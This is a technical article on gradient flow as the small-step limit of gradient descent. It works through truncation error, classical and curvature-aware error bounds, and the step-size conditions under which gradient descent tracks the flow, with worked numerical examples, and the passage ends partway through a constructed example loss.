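# Gradient flow as the continuous limit of gradient descent: step size, truncation error and the accuracy of the approximation

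## What is gradient flow, and why is gradient descent a discrete version of it?

Gradient descent is the basic algorithm for training machine-learning models, and most of the methods that train modern neural networks are variations on it. A neural network has a long list of adjustable numbers, its weights, which together form a vector θ. The loss f(θ) is a single number that measures how badly the network with those weights fits its training data; usually it is the average, over all the training examples, of the error on each one. Training is a search for weights that make f small. The gradient ∇f(θ), the vector of partial derivatives of f, points in the direction in which the loss climbs fastest, so gradient descent moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction, recomputes the gradient there, and moves again:

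θ_{k+1} = θ_k − η∇f(θ_k).

Here k counts the steps, θ_0 is the vector of initial weights, and η is the step size, or learning rate. Practical training usually estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples, a method called stochastic gradient descent. Using the gradient of the full loss removes this randomness, so the same initial weights and step size always produce the same sequence of weights.

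Gradient flow is the smooth curve that the iterates of gradient descent approach as the step size shrinks to zero. Much of the mathematical theory of deep learning is about this curve rather than the discrete steps that computers run.

### From the update to the differential equation

To get from one to the other, move θ_k to the left-hand side of the update and divide by η:

(θ_{k+1} − θ_k)/η = −∇f(θ_k).

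Now suppose that a smooth curve θ(t) passes through the weights that gradient descent produces, and that it reaches θ_k at time t = kη. The left-hand side is then the average velocity of the curve over a short interval of length η. As η goes to zero, the average velocity becomes the derivative, and the update becomes a differential equation:

dθ/dt = −∇f(θ), with θ(0) = θ_0.

RBC Borealis, the Royal Bank of Canada's AI research institute, takes this approach in a tutorial on the subject. At every moment, the weights move with a velocity equal to minus the gradient at their current position.

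Training time, t = kη, is the number of steps times the step size, not elapsed seconds. For example, 500 steps at η = 0.01 and 5,000 steps at η = 0.001 both reach t = 5. The number of steps alone would not work as a measure of time, because after any fixed number of steps the weights approach θ_0 as η shrinks. Statistical work on when to stop training, such as *Gradient-Flow Optimization as Dynamic Random-Effects Inference* (2026), also measures time this way.

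Gradient descent can also be derived from gradient flow. In the eighteenth century, Leonhard Euler proposed a way to approximate the solution of a differential equation dθ/dt = g(θ) when no formula for it is available. His method computes the velocity g at the current point, moves in a straight line at that velocity for a time η, and then recomputes the velocity, so that θ_{k+1} = θ_k + ηg(θ_k). Setting g = −∇f gives exactly gradient descent. Elkabetz and Cohen (2021), in *Continuous vs. Discrete Optimization of Deep Neural Networks*, start from this identity and join the successive weights with straight segments. This turns gradient descent into a polygonal curve that they can compare with the flow at every time t.

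Gradient descent deviates from gradient flow because each Euler step is straight while the true curve bends. For a reasonably smooth loss, the resulting gap at a fixed training time is proportional to the step size η. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) relies on this classical result when it simulates gradient flow by running gradient descent. In numerical analysis, the steps are a way to approximate the curve, but in machine learning, gradient descent is the actual training procedure and the flow helps us understand it. A training run that departs from the flow has therefore not necessarily gone wrong.

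### Curvature, with one weight and with many

How quickly gradient descent and gradient flow separate depends on how quickly the gradient changes with position. For a single weight, the second derivative measures this change. *The Map Behind the Flow* (Hofmann, 2026) uses the example of the double well f(x) = ¼(x² − 1)², which has minima at x = ±1 and a bump between them at x = 0. Its second derivative, 3x² − 1, is −1 at the top of the bump, where the loss curves downward; 2 at either minimum; and 11 at x = ±2, where the walls are steep and get steeper farther out.

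With many weights there are many second derivatives, one for each pair of weights, and the Hessian H is the matrix that collects them. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions, positive where the loss curves up and negative where it curves down. Two summaries of the Hessian recur throughout the theory:

- Sharpness is the largest eigenvalue at the current weights. In the double well it is 2 at a minimum and −1 on the bump, and it changes as training moves the weights. Gradient descent on a quadratic loss diverges once the sharpness exceeds 2/η.
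- The smoothness constant β is an upper bound on the absolute value of every eigenvalue throughout a region. It caps how fast the gradient can change there: between two points of a convex region, the gradients differ by at most β times the distance. For the double well between −2 and 2, β = 11. Over the whole line no finite β exists.

The simplest case is a bowl with constant curvature h, f(θ) = ½hθ². Gradient flow shrinks the weight smoothly, θ(t) = e^{−ht}θ_0, while gradient descent multiplies it by 1 − ηh at every step. With ηh = 0.5 and a start at 1, gradient descent moves to 0.5 and then 0.25, while the flow is at 0.61 and 0.37 at the corresponding times η and 2η.

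### When the curve exists, and why its loss never rises

A differential equation may have no solution, or more than one. The Picard–Lindelöf theorem is the standard guarantee that gradient flow has exactly one curve from each starting point. It requires the gradient to be locally Lipschitz, meaning that every point has a neighborhood where β is finite. In Elkabetz and Cohen's version, the curve either continues for all time or goes to infinity in finite time.

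A gradient flow solution can reach infinity in finite time. For example, the loss f(x) = −x⁴/4 has no lower bound, and its flow equation is dx/dt = x³. The solution starting from x = 1 reaches infinity at t = ½. Gradient descent from the same point stays finite at every step, so after t = ½ it has no flow solution to approximate.

Ordinary losses cannot fall below zero, and that turns out to be enough. The reason lies in the most useful property of gradient flow, which takes one line to prove with the chain rule:

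df/dt = ∇f · dθ/dt = −‖∇f‖² ≤ 0.

Along the flow, the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared speed of the weights, so it never rises. If f has a lower bound m, the integral of the squared speed over time is at most f(θ_0) − m. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the weights travel at most √(T(f(θ_0) − m)) in a time T, so they cannot reach infinity in finite time. Nguyen and Montúfar (2026), in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, state that for neural networks whose loss is bounded below and has a locally Lipschitz gradient, the flow exists and is unique for all t ≥ 0, whatever the data and the initial weights. Networks with smooth activation functions such as tanh or GELU meet the Lipschitz condition when the loss function is also smooth.

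The usual guarantee that gradient flow is unique does not cover networks with the ReLU activation, max(0, z), because their gradient jumps at the kink. For these networks, *Existence, uniqueness, and convergence rates for gradient flows* (2021) proves uniqueness only within a suitable class of solutions. If the loss is convex, the flow is unique even when the loss has kinks. Santambrogio (2017), in *{Euclidean, metric, and Wasserstein} gradient flows*, shows that two flows on a convex loss never move apart, so two that start at the same point stay together.

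Unlike gradient flow, gradient descent can increase the loss. On the double well with η = 0.9, a single step from x = 1.27 crosses the minimum to x = 0.57 and raises the loss from 0.094 to 0.114. Hofmann shows that for step sizes up to 2(√2 − 1), about 0.83, the loss falls at every step from every starting point that leads to a minimum. Between 0.83 and 1, gradient descent still converges from all of those points, but the loss may rise on the way.

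Santambrogio contrasts this with the implicit Euler scheme, which uses the gradient at the point where the step arrives: θ_{k+1} = θ_k − η∇f(θ_{k+1}). If each step is chosen to minimize f(x) + ‖x − θ_k‖²/(2η), the loss never rises, because staying at θ_k is always an option. However, each step requires solving an equation for θ_{k+1}, which takes far too much computation for a large network.

### What theorists gain from the flow

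The one-line proof above is a typical example of why gradient flow is easier to analyze than gradient descent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that in continuous time one can differentiate the loss and bound the result, whereas the same argument for gradient descent needs extra conditions on the step size.

Some flows have exact solutions. On the double well, write u = x². The flow becomes du/dt = 2u(1 − u), the logistic equation, whose solution is the S-shaped curve u(t) = u_0/(u_0 + (1 − u_0)e^{−2t}). Gradient descent on the same loss repeats the map u → u(1 − η(u − 1))², which has no such formula at a general step size; Hofmann finds cycles and eventually chaos once η is large enough. Exact solutions also exist for some more realistic models. *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* replaces the loss of word2vec,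 an algorithm that represents words as vectors, with a fourth-degree approximation and solves the resulting gradient flow exactly. The solution depends only on the statistics of the text and the training settings, and in it the model learns one independent direction at a time.

Gradient flow also has conservation laws, which are functions of the weights that stay constant along every flow of a given architecture, whatever the data. The smallest example is a two-layer network with one weight in each layer, x and y, and the loss ½(xy − 1)². With the error r = xy − 1, the flow is dx/dt = −ry and dy/dt = −rx, so x² − y² changes at the rate −2rxy + 2rxy = 0. Every point with xy = 1 has zero loss, and the conserved quantity determines which of them training will find. *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow* (2023) shows that the linear and ReLU architectures it analyzes have no conservation laws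 beyond those already known.

Finite steps break these laws slowly. The gradient of a conserved quantity is always perpendicular to the gradient of the loss, so a gradient step is tangent to a level surface of the conserved quantity and leaves it only because the surface curves away, by an amount of order η². Hofmann gives an exact formula for the two-weight network, in which each step multiplies x² − y² by 1 − η²r². With η = 0.4, one step from x = 2, y = 1 leads to x = 1.6, y = 0.2, and x² − y² drops from 3 to 2.52.

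For larger networks, *Transformative or Conservative?* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2025) bounds the average drift after k steps of stochastic gradient descent by a constant times η²k, provided the gradients stay bounded on average. Since kη = t, the bound is proportional to ηt, so at any fixed training time it goes to zero with the step size. In experiments training ResNet-18, an image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 image collection with step sizes from 0.001 to 0.005, the drift did scale as η². Those runs lasted only 50 steps, so they are weak evidence about a full training run. At large step sizes, some of the conservation laws can break while others hold, and *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis* (2026) works out which ones break.

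### What the flow leaves out

Gradient flow has no steps, so analyzing it does not show how many steps a computer would need. Gradient descent takes 100 steps to reach t = 10 at η = 0.1 and 10,000 at η = 0.001, and each step requires a pass through the training data. Elkabetz and Cohen count this among the main shortcomings of continuous analyses.

A fast convergence rate in t is not useful by itself. *On Accelerated Methods in Optimization* (2015) illustrates this with time dilation, in which traversing the same curve at a higher speed makes convergence as fast as one likes. For example, multiplying the loss by 100 makes the flow follow the same curve 100 times faster. But it also multiplies the curvature by 100, so gradient descent needs a step size 100 times smaller to behave as before, and the number of steps stays the same.

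### Three senses of "close"

When someone claims that gradient descent is close to gradient flow, the claim can mean several things.

The most demanding definition requires *the same weights at the same time*, meaning that ‖θ_k − θ(kη)‖ stays below some tolerance ε for every step up to a chosen training time. Elkabetz and Cohen use this definition, and so do the error bounds of numerical analysis.

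A weaker claim is that gradient descent follows the same path as the flow at a different pace. Every θ_k then lies near some point of the curve, though the flow may pass that point earlier or later than time kη. In the bowl with ηh = 0.5, gradient descent lands on 0.5 and 0.25. The flow passes through both points, but it takes time 0.69/h to cover the same distance as each step, compared with the step size η = 0.5/h. With several weights, even this weaker claim usually fails for large steps, because gradient descent runs ahead of the flow by more in sharply curved directions than in flat ones, and no single adjustment of the time corrects them all.

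The weakest form of agreement between gradient descent and gradient flow is reaching *the same final loss*. If we run the two-weight network again from x = 2, y = 1 with η = 0.4, gradient descent settles near (1.64, 0.61) and gradient flow at (1.82, 0.55). Both have zero loss, but their weights differ, with x² − y² equal to 2.33 for gradient descent and 3 for gradient flow.

If the weights match at matching times, the other two also match over the same stretch of training, because the loss is continuous, but the converse does not hold. A matching final loss may be enough for someone who only needs to know that training will succeed. Using a conservation law to predict *which* solution training finds requires the weights themselves to agree.

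## How large is the error of one step, and how do the errors add up?

Numerical analysts use two measures of the gap between gradient descent and gradient flow at matching times. The *local truncation error* is the error of a single step that starts exactly on the solution curve. The *global error* is the gap after k steps, e_k = θ(kη) − θ_k. The local error takes only a short calculation, but the global error takes more care because an error made early in a run affects every later step.

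### One step

Suppose that the weights θ lie on the gradient flow curve. The flow leaves θ with velocity −∇f(θ), and this velocity changes as the weights move, because the gradient changes. The chain rule gives the acceleration:

d²θ/dt² = −H dθ/dt = H∇f.

A Taylor expansion over a time η then gives the position of the flow,

θ(η) = θ − η∇f + (η²/2)H∇f + O(η³),

where O(η³) stands for terms that shrink at least as fast as η³. Gradient descent moves to θ − η∇f and stops there. The local truncation error is the difference:

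flow minus step = (η²/2)H∇f + O(η³).

*Learning the identity* (2026) derives the same expansion as the first step toward a corrected differential equation that matches gradient descent more closely.

The error arises because a gradient step keeps its initial speed, while the flow's speed changes continuously. In a bowl, the flow slows down as it nears the bottom, so the step lands ahead of it. On a bump, the flow speeds up as it leaves the top, so the step falls behind. For the bowl f = ½θ², starting at θ = 1 with η = 0.1, the step lands on 0.9 and the flow reaches e^{−0.1} ≈ 0.9048. The gap is about 0.0048, and the formula gives 0.005.

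The error depends on the product H∇f, so neither high curvature nor a large gradient alone is enough to produce it. Sharp curvature in a direction where the gradient has no component adds nothing at order η². The size of H∇f is at most β‖∇f‖, with equality only when the gradient points along a direction of greatest curvature.

### From one step to many

Reaching a training time t takes t/η steps. If each step contributes an error of about η²/2 times some constant, the total is proportional to (t/η) × η² = ηt. Lakoba's lecture notes, *Simple Euler method and its modifications*, give the rule of thumb that the global error is the number of steps times the local error. Halving the step size quarters each error but doubles the number of steps, so the total halves.

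Euler's method is called *first-order accurate* because its global error scales as the first power of η. Kværnø (2009), in *Eulers method*, demonstrates this by solving dy/dt = −2ty from t = 0 to t = 1. With step sizes of 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and 0.0125, the errors at t = 1 are 0.0138, 0.0065, 0.00316 and 0.00156. Each halving of the step size divides the error by slightly more than 2, and the ratio gets closer to 2 as the steps shrink.

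Higher-order methods are more accurate because they compute the slope more than once per step. Lakoba's "modified Euler" method takes a trial step, computes the slope there, and then moves from the original point using the average of the two slopes. This reproduces the η² term of the flow, so the local error is of order η³ and the global error is of order η². For the quadratic ½θ² with η = 0.1, ten steps of this method from θ = 1 miss the flow by 0.0007. Ten steps of gradient descent miss it by 0.019 but use half as many gradients.

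The scaling with η assumes a fixed training time. For a fixed *number* of steps, the global error stays of order η², like that of a single step. *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training* (2023) proves more generally that a flow that matches one gradient step with an error of order η^p also matches several steps with an error of the same order. The bound grows in proportion to the number of steps and gives no guarantee as that number goes to infinity.

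### The classical bound

Multiplying the local error by the number of steps leaves out the effect of earlier errors on later steps. After the first step, gradient descent is off the curve, so it computes the second gradient at a slightly wrong point. The second step therefore has the wrong direction and length, in addition to its own local error. The classical proof, which Lakoba and Kværnø both give for a single variable, accounts for this.

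The error bound uses two constants. M is an upper bound on the size of the flow's acceleration, ‖d²θ/dt²‖ = ‖H∇f‖, up to the final time T. L is the Lipschitz constant of the gradient on a region that contains both the flow and the iterates. If the loss is twice differentiable and the region is convex, L is the smoothness constant β.

Over one step, the flow satisfies

θ((k+1)η) = θ(kη) − η∇f(θ(kη)) + d_k, with ‖d_k‖ ≤ ½η²M,

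where d_k is the local truncation error. Subtracting the gradient descent update θ_{k+1} = θ_k − η∇f(θ_k) gives an exact recursion for the global error:

e_{k+1} = e_k − η[∇f(θ(kη)) − ∇f(θ_k)] + d_k.

The gradient difference in brackets has norm at most L‖e_k‖. By the triangle inequality,

‖e_{k+1}‖ ≤ (1 + ηL)‖e_k‖ + ½η²M.

So in each step the old error grows by at most a factor 1 + ηL, and at most ½η²M of new error joins it. Both runs start from the same weights, so e_0 = 0. Applying the inequality k times produces a geometric series:

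‖e_k‖ ≤ ½η²M[1 + (1 + ηL) + … + (1 + ηL)^{k−1}] = (ηM/2L)[(1 + ηL)^k − 1].

Finally, 1 + x ≤ e^x for every x, so (1 + ηL)^k ≤ e^{ηLk}, and kη is at most T. The result is the classical bound:

‖θ(kη) − θ_k‖ ≤ (ηM/2L)(e^{LT} − 1).

For fixed T, M and L, the bound is proportional to η, so gradient descent converges to gradient flow as the step size goes to zero. When LT is small, e^{LT} − 1 is close to LT and the bound reduces to ½ηMT, the number of steps times the largest local error. When LT is large, the bound grows roughly exponentially with T.

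M and L depend on the loss, which changes with every training example added. *Asymptotic Analysis via Stochastic Differential Equations of Gradient Descent Algorithms* (2017) treats a loss averaged over n random data points. Under its assumptions on the loss, L and the largest acceleration stay bounded as n increases, with probability close to one, so the error remains of order η.

The limit of small steps has one practical catch, which is rounding. A computer stores weights to a limited number of digits, so each step carries a further error of up to some r that does not shrink with η. Lakoba adds r to ½η²M in the proof, and the bound becomes

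(ηM/2L + r/(ηL))(e^{LT} − 1).

The second term grows as η falls because a smaller η requires more steps, and so more roundings. The total is smallest at η = √(2r/M). With M = 1 and r = 10^{−16}, typical of double-precision arithmetic, this is about 10^{−8}, far below any step size used in training. In single precision, with r about 6 × 10^{−8}, it is about 0.0003, which is much closer to the step sizes used in training. These figures are pessimistic because the proof allows all the rounding errors to point the same way, while in practice many cancel.

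### The leading-order error

The classical bound is a ceiling. For small η one can do better and calculate the error itself, up to a correction of order η². To do this, return to the exact recursion and approximate the two terms that the proof only bounded. The gradient difference is close to He_k, and the local error is close to (η²/2)H∇f, so

e_{k+1} ≈ e_k − ηHe_k + (η²/2)H∇f.

Since the global error is of order η, write e_k = ηE(t) with t = kη. Dividing by η² gives

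(E(t + η) − E(t))/η ≈ −HE + ½H∇f.

As η goes to zero, the left-hand side becomes a derivative, just as it did when the gradient descent update became gradient flow. The conclusion is that

θ(t) − θ_k = ηE(t) + O(η²), where dE/dt = −HE + ½H∇f and E(0) = 0,

with H and ∇f evaluated along the flow. This holds at any fixed time for a loss with three continuous derivatives near the curve.

The term ½H∇f is the rate, set by the flow's acceleration, at which local truncation errors add new error. The term −HE describes how existing error changes. In a direction of curvature h, each step multiplies the existing gap by about 1 − ηh. The gap shrinks where the loss curves upward, because two paths descending into the same valley approach each other, and grows where the loss curves downward.

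Kværnø illustrates how local errors carry forward with a drawing known as Lady Windermere's fan, after the Oscar Wilde play. It shows the exact solution through each point that Euler's method computes. Neighboring curves start one local error apart and then move apart or closer together, depending on the equation. The global error is the distance between the first and last curves at the final time.

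On a quadratic loss H is constant and the equation has an explicit solution, E(t) = (t/2)H∇f(θ(t)). Differentiating it with d(∇f)/dt = −H∇f confirms this. The global error is then approximately

(t/η) × (η²/2)H∇f(θ(t)),

the number of steps times the local error at the *end* of the run. So the rule of thumb is exactly right at leading order on a quadratic, provided that one uses the last local error and not the first, which may be far larger.

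### A worked example

For the earlier bowl f = ½θ², starting at θ = 1, the flow is e^{−t}, gradient descent gives (1 − η)^k, and H = 1. The leading-order error is ηE(t) = ½ηte^{−t}. The classical bound is ½η(e^t − 1), since L = 1 and the acceleration e^{−t} is largest at the start, where it equals 1, so M = 1.

| η | t | Flow | Descent | Error | Leading-order estimate | Classical bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
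| 0.1 | 1 | 0.3679 | 0.3487 | 0.019 | 0.018 | 0.086 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.3679 | 0.3585 | 0.0094 | 0.0092 | 0.043 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.00674 | 0.00515 | 0.0016 | 0.0017 | 7.4 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 0.00674 | 0.00592 | 0.00082 | 0.00084 | 3.7 |

Halving the step size halves the error, as expected, and the leading-order estimate is within about 7% of the true error in every row. The error rises from zero, peaks at t = 1, and then shrinks as both paths settle at the minimum. As a fraction of the remaining distance from the minimum, however, it keeps growing, by about η/2 per unit of time. With η = 0.1, gradient descent is 5% below the flow at t = 1 and 24% below it at t = 5. Whether the approximation is good therefore depends on whether one cares about the weights or about how fast they converge.

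The example also shows what goes wrong if we ignore how each step changes the error carried into it. Miyagawa (2022), in *Toward Equation of Motion for Deep Neural Networks*, derives the exact recursion above and then drops the gradient-difference term because it is one power of η smaller than the local error. The global error becomes a plain sum of (η²/2)H∇f over the steps. This is valid for a fixed number of steps, when e_k is still of order η². By a fixed training time, e_k has grown to order η, so the dropped term ηHe_k is of order η², the same as the local error. On the bowl with η = 0.1, the plain sum gives 0.033 at t = 1, while the true error is 0.019. At t = 5 it gives 0.052, more than 30 times the true error.

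Even so, in Miyagawa's own test, on a neural network trained at η = 0.01, the sum came close to the measured gap between gradient descent and gradient flow. The plotted gap was at most 1% of the norm of the weights, and most of it arose in the first 100 steps. Miyagawa's explanation is that gradients tend to be large and the loss less smooth at the start of training, which makes H∇f large too.

### Why the classical bound is so loose

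At t = 5 with η = 0.1, the bound is 7.4, about 4,700 times the true error. Both paths stay between 0 and 1, so they can never be more than 1 apart, and the bound adds no information.

Replacing 1.1^50 by e^5 in the last step of the proof contributes little to this factor, since the bound would be 5.8 without it. The triangle inequality contributes the most. In the bowl each step multiplies the old error by 1 − η = 0.9, but the proof uses only the size of the curvature and so allows for 1 + η = 1.1. Using 0.9 and changing nothing else would reduce the bound from 5.8 to 0.050, and bounds that use the sign of the curvature improve on this one in the same way. The remaining factor of about 30 comes from M, which bounds the acceleration at every step by its value at t = 0, although by t = 5 the acceleration has fallen to less than 1% of that value.

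The exponential factor in the classical bound can't be dropped, because for some losses the error does grow exponentially. One example is the inverted bowl f = −½θ², where the flow from θ = 1 is e^t and the leading-order error is ½ηte^t. With η = 0.1, the flow reaches 2.718 at t = 1 and gradient descent reaches 2.594. The error is 0.125, and the classical bound is 0.23, less than twice as much. The bound depends on L but not on the sign of the curvature, so it has to cover the inverted bowl as well as the ordinary one, and this makes it very loose for the ordinary bowl.

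Least squares, a problem with no bumps, pays the same price when the general theorem is applied to it. The problem is to fit responses y by a linear function Xθ of the data, with the loss ‖y − Xθ‖²/(2n) for n data points. Its Hessian XᵀX/n is constant and has no negative eigenvalues. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2019), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, take the classical bound from a numerical analysis textbook and apply it to gradient descent from θ = 0. If s is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian and η < 1/s, the error at every step up to time T is at most

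(η‖Xᵀy‖/(2n))(e^{sT} − 1).

This is the classical bound with the constants filled in. Here L = s, and the initial gradient has norm ‖Xᵀy‖/n. The gradient's norm only decreases along the flow, so the norm of the acceleration H∇f is at most s‖Xᵀy‖/n. Taking this value as M gives M/L = ‖Xᵀy‖/n.

Ali and his coauthors need the bound to carry a statistical result over from gradient flow to gradient descent. They compare gradient flow stopped at time t with ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large coefficients) at penalty strength 1/t. For every t, the expected squared error of the flow's coefficients is at most 1.69 times that of ridge. They note that the same conclusions hold for gradient descent if η is small enough. For the bound to guarantee this, η must be exponentially small in sT. At sT = 10, the factor e^{sT} − 1 is about 22,000.

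The loss is quadratic along each eigenvector of the Hessian. If the curvature in that direction is h, the leading-order equation gives an error at time t of about ½η × hte^{−ht} times the initial gradient in that direction. Since xe^{−x} is never more than 1/e ≈ 0.37, the error of the whole weight vector is at most about 0.37 × η‖Xᵀy‖/(2n) at any time. The bound of Ali and colleagues has the same prefactor, but with 22,000 in place of 0.37.

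## How small must the step be for gradient descent to follow gradient flow over a whole run?

The classical bound allows old errors to grow by a factor of 1 + ηL at every step, whether the loss curves up or down. A 1993 textbook by Ernst Hairer, Syvert Nørsett and Gerhard Wanner on solving differential equations numerically gives a sharper bound that uses the sign of the curvature as well as its size. Elkabetz and Cohen restate this bound as the "Fundamental Theorem" and turn it into a condition on the step size of gradient descent.

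### A bound that uses the sign of the curvature

The theorem covers any differential equation dθ/dt = g(t, θ) with a continuously differentiable g. It compares the solution θ(t) with the polygonal curve θ̄(t) that joins the points of Euler's method by straight segments. Two functions of time enter the bound:

- m(t) is an upper bound on the largest eigenvalue of ½(J + Jᵀ), where J is the matrix of partial derivatives of g with respect to θ. It must hold at every point on the straight line between θ(t) and θ̄(t).
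- δ(t) is an upper bound on the *defect*, the difference between the polygon's actual velocity at time t and the velocity g(t, θ̄(t)) that the equation prescribes at the polygon's position.

Write A(t) for the integral of m from 0 to t. Then, for as long as the solution exists,

‖θ(t) − θ̄(t)‖ ≤ e^{A(t)} ( ‖θ(0) − θ̄(0)‖ + ∫₀ᵗ e^{−A(s)} δ(s) ds ).

For gradient flow, g = −∇f and J = −H, where H is the Hessian of f. Because H is symmetric, m(t) only has to be at least −λ_min, where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of H. So m must be positive where the loss curves downward in some direction, but can be negative where it curves upward in every direction.

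The proof for gradient flow takes a few lines. Let e be the gap between the two curves. The flow's velocity is −∇f(θ), and the polygon's is −∇f(θ_k), the gradient at the start of the current segment. Split their difference into two parts: the change in the gradient between θ and θ̄, and the defect. The part of the first that points along e equals −eᵀH̄e/‖e‖, where H̄ is the average Hessian on the line between the curves, and this is at most m‖e‖. The defect adds at most δ. So the length of the gap satisfies

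d‖e‖/dt ≤ m(t)‖e‖ + δ(t),

and solving this inequality gives the theorem. It has the same form as the equation for a debt with interest rate m and new borrowing at rate δ. When m is negative, part of the debt disappears at every moment.

### From the bound to a step size

Using the theorem directly requires knowing where gradient descent goes, because m(t) has to hold on the line between the two curves. Elkabetz and Cohen remove this requirement by choosing a tolerance ε in advance and considering the tube of all points within ε of the flow up to a final time T. Let β and G be upper bounds on the size of the Hessian and the norm of the gradient in this tube, and let m(t) be at least −λ_min everywhere within ε of θ(t). All three now depend only on the loss near the flow.

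Their Theorem 3 states that gradient descent stays within ε of the flow, ‖θ_k − θ(kη)‖ ≤ ε for every step up to time T, if η is smaller than the lowest value that

(ε − e^{A(t)}‖θ_0 − θ(0)‖) / (βG ∫₀ᵗ e^{A(t) − A(s)} ds)

takes at any time t up to T. The two runs may start from different weights, but the initial gap uses up part of the tolerance, and the theorem allows it to grow by the factor e^{A(t)}. If they start together, the numerator is just ε.

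The denominator comes from the defect. Within one step, the polygon moves at most ηG from θ_k, so the gradient changes by at most βGη, and we take this bound as δ. The constants β, G and m hold only inside the tube, so we must also show that gradient descent stays there. If it left, there would be a first moment at which the gap reached ε. The polygon would have been in the tube until then, so the constants would be valid and the Fundamental Theorem would give a gap strictly below ε at that moment, which is a contradiction.

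Doubling β or G therefore halves the allowed step, because these constants determine how much new error each step adds. The rate m has a very different effect because it determines how existing error grows, and that growth compounds. For example, in a valley whose walls have curvature 100 and which never curves downward, the classical bound at T = 1 contains the factor e^{100}, about 3 × 10^43. Since m = 0 in this valley, the new bound is 100 × Gη.

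### Three cases with numbers

Corollary 4 of Elkabetz and Cohen replaces the tube by the whole space. It assumes that the loss is never negative and that β bounds the size of the Hessian everywhere. A gradient step of length 1/β then lowers the loss by at least ‖∇f‖²/(2β), and since the loss cannot fall below zero, ‖∇f‖ ≤ √(2βf). The loss never rises along the flow, so within ε of the flow the gradient is at most

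G = √(2βf(θ_0)) + βε.

Now let m be a single number, minus the smallest Hessian eigenvalue anywhere in space. If gradient descent and the flow start from the same weights, the step size condition becomes

- η < ε|m|/(βG) if m < 0, when the loss is *strongly convex* (it curves upward at a rate of at least |m| in every direction, everywhere);
- η < ε/(βGT) if m = 0, when it is convex but may have flat directions;
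- η < εm/(βG(e^{mT} − 1)) if m > 0, when it curves downward somewhere.

With β = 1, an initial loss of 0.5 and ε = 0.01, G is 1.01 and ε/(βG) is 0.0099. The corollary then gives these limits:

| Loss | m | Largest η, T = 10 | Steps | Largest η, T = 100 | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex | −0.1 | 0.00099 | 10,100 | 0.00099 | 101,000 |
| Convex | 0 | 0.00099 | 10,100 | 0.000099 | 1.01 million |
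| Non-convex | 1 | 4.5 × 10^{−7} | 22 million | 3.7 × 10^{−46} | 2.7 × 10^47 |

The first two rows match at T = 10 only because 1/|m| is 10. In the strongly convex case the limit doesn't depend on T, so a step that is small enough for a short run is small enough for any run. In the non-convex case, even the limit for T = 10 is so small that rounding errors could dominate in single precision, and the limit for T = 100 is too small for any computer to use.

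These conditions are sufficient, but they can be much stricter than necessary. On a quadratic loss with the same constants, the leading-order formula gives an error of at most about 0.18η at any time, so a step of about 0.05 would keep gradient descent within 0.01 of the flow. The corollary allows a step only one-fiftieth as large.

### Convex losses

For convex losses, a direct argument that doesn't use the Fundamental Theorem gives the same scaling as the corollary. Tsiolis, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SGD in Multiclass Logistic Regression*, use this argument for a linear classifier that sorts inputs into K classes, some much more common than others. They train the classifier on the cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for classification, averaged over the whole data distribution. This loss is convex in the weights and has a finite smoothness constant L.

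Take two different weight vectors and apply one gradient step to each. The step multiplies their difference by I − ηH̄, where I is the identity matrix and H̄ is again an average Hessian. For a convex loss, the eigenvalues of H̄ lie between 0 and L, so if η ≤ 2/L, every eigenvalue of I − ηH̄ lies between −1 and 1, and the step can't push the two points apart. Old errors therefore never grow. Each step adds a new error of at most ½Lη² times the gradient norm. That norm never rises along a convex flow, and here it is at most 1 at the start, because training begins at zero weights and the class averages have length 1. After T/η steps,

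‖θ_k − θ(kη)‖ ≤ ½LηT.

With L = 1 and η = 0.001, the gap at T = 100 is at most 0.05. For a general convex loss, the bound has an extra factor ‖∇f(θ_0)‖.

Tsiolis and colleagues show that if the classifier instead trains on one random example per step, it stays within √(2ηST/p) of full gradient descent with probability at least 1 − p, where S is the average squared length of the inputs. This gap is of order √η, so when the step size is small, choosing examples at random matters more than taking steps of finite length.

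For least squares, the linear bound replaces the factor e^{sT} − 1 in the bound of Ali and his coauthors with sT. At sT = 10, the factor is 10 instead of 22,000. The linear bound is still loose, mostly because it uses the initial gradient at every step. If a convex loss has a minimum at distance D from the starting weights, the size of the gradient along the flow is at most D/t at time t. Summing the local errors with this smaller gradient gives a total that grows only like the logarithm of T.

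If the loss is strongly convex, with curvature at least α in every direction, gradient steps pull points together. For η ≤ 1/β, each step multiplies an existing error by at most 1 − ηα. An error of size R shrinks by at least ηαR, while the step adds at most ½η²βG, where G now bounds the gradient along the flow. The two balance at

R = ηβG/(2α),

so an error that starts below R can never exceed it. Orvieto and Lucchi (2019), in *Shadowing Properties of Optimization Algorithms*, prove this bound and check it on the bowl ½x² from x = 1 with η = 0.1. The formula gives 0.05, and the largest actual gap is about 0.02. The bound allows steps about twice as large as the corollary does, because Elkabetz and Cohen use the largest defect within a step and not its average.

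### Where an exponentially small step is unavoidable

On the inverted bowl f = −½x², where m = 1, the error grows exponentially, which suggests that the non-convex case of the corollary can't be much improved. At t = 10 with η = 0.01, the flow has reached 22,026x₀ and gradient descent 20,959x₀, a gap of 1,067x₀.

However, the relative gap is only 5%, and it comes entirely from a delay of 0.05 in time, since the flow passed through 20,959x₀ at t = 9.95. With a single weight there is only one path downhill, so gradient descent can differ from the flow only in timing, as long as its steps are too short to jump over a minimum. If we care about where training goes and not when, gradient descent follows this flow very well.

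Elkabetz and Cohen therefore construct a loss for which a delay can't explain the gap. It has at least three weights, of which three matter:

f(q) = φ(q₁) + φ̄(q₂) + 6aq₃².

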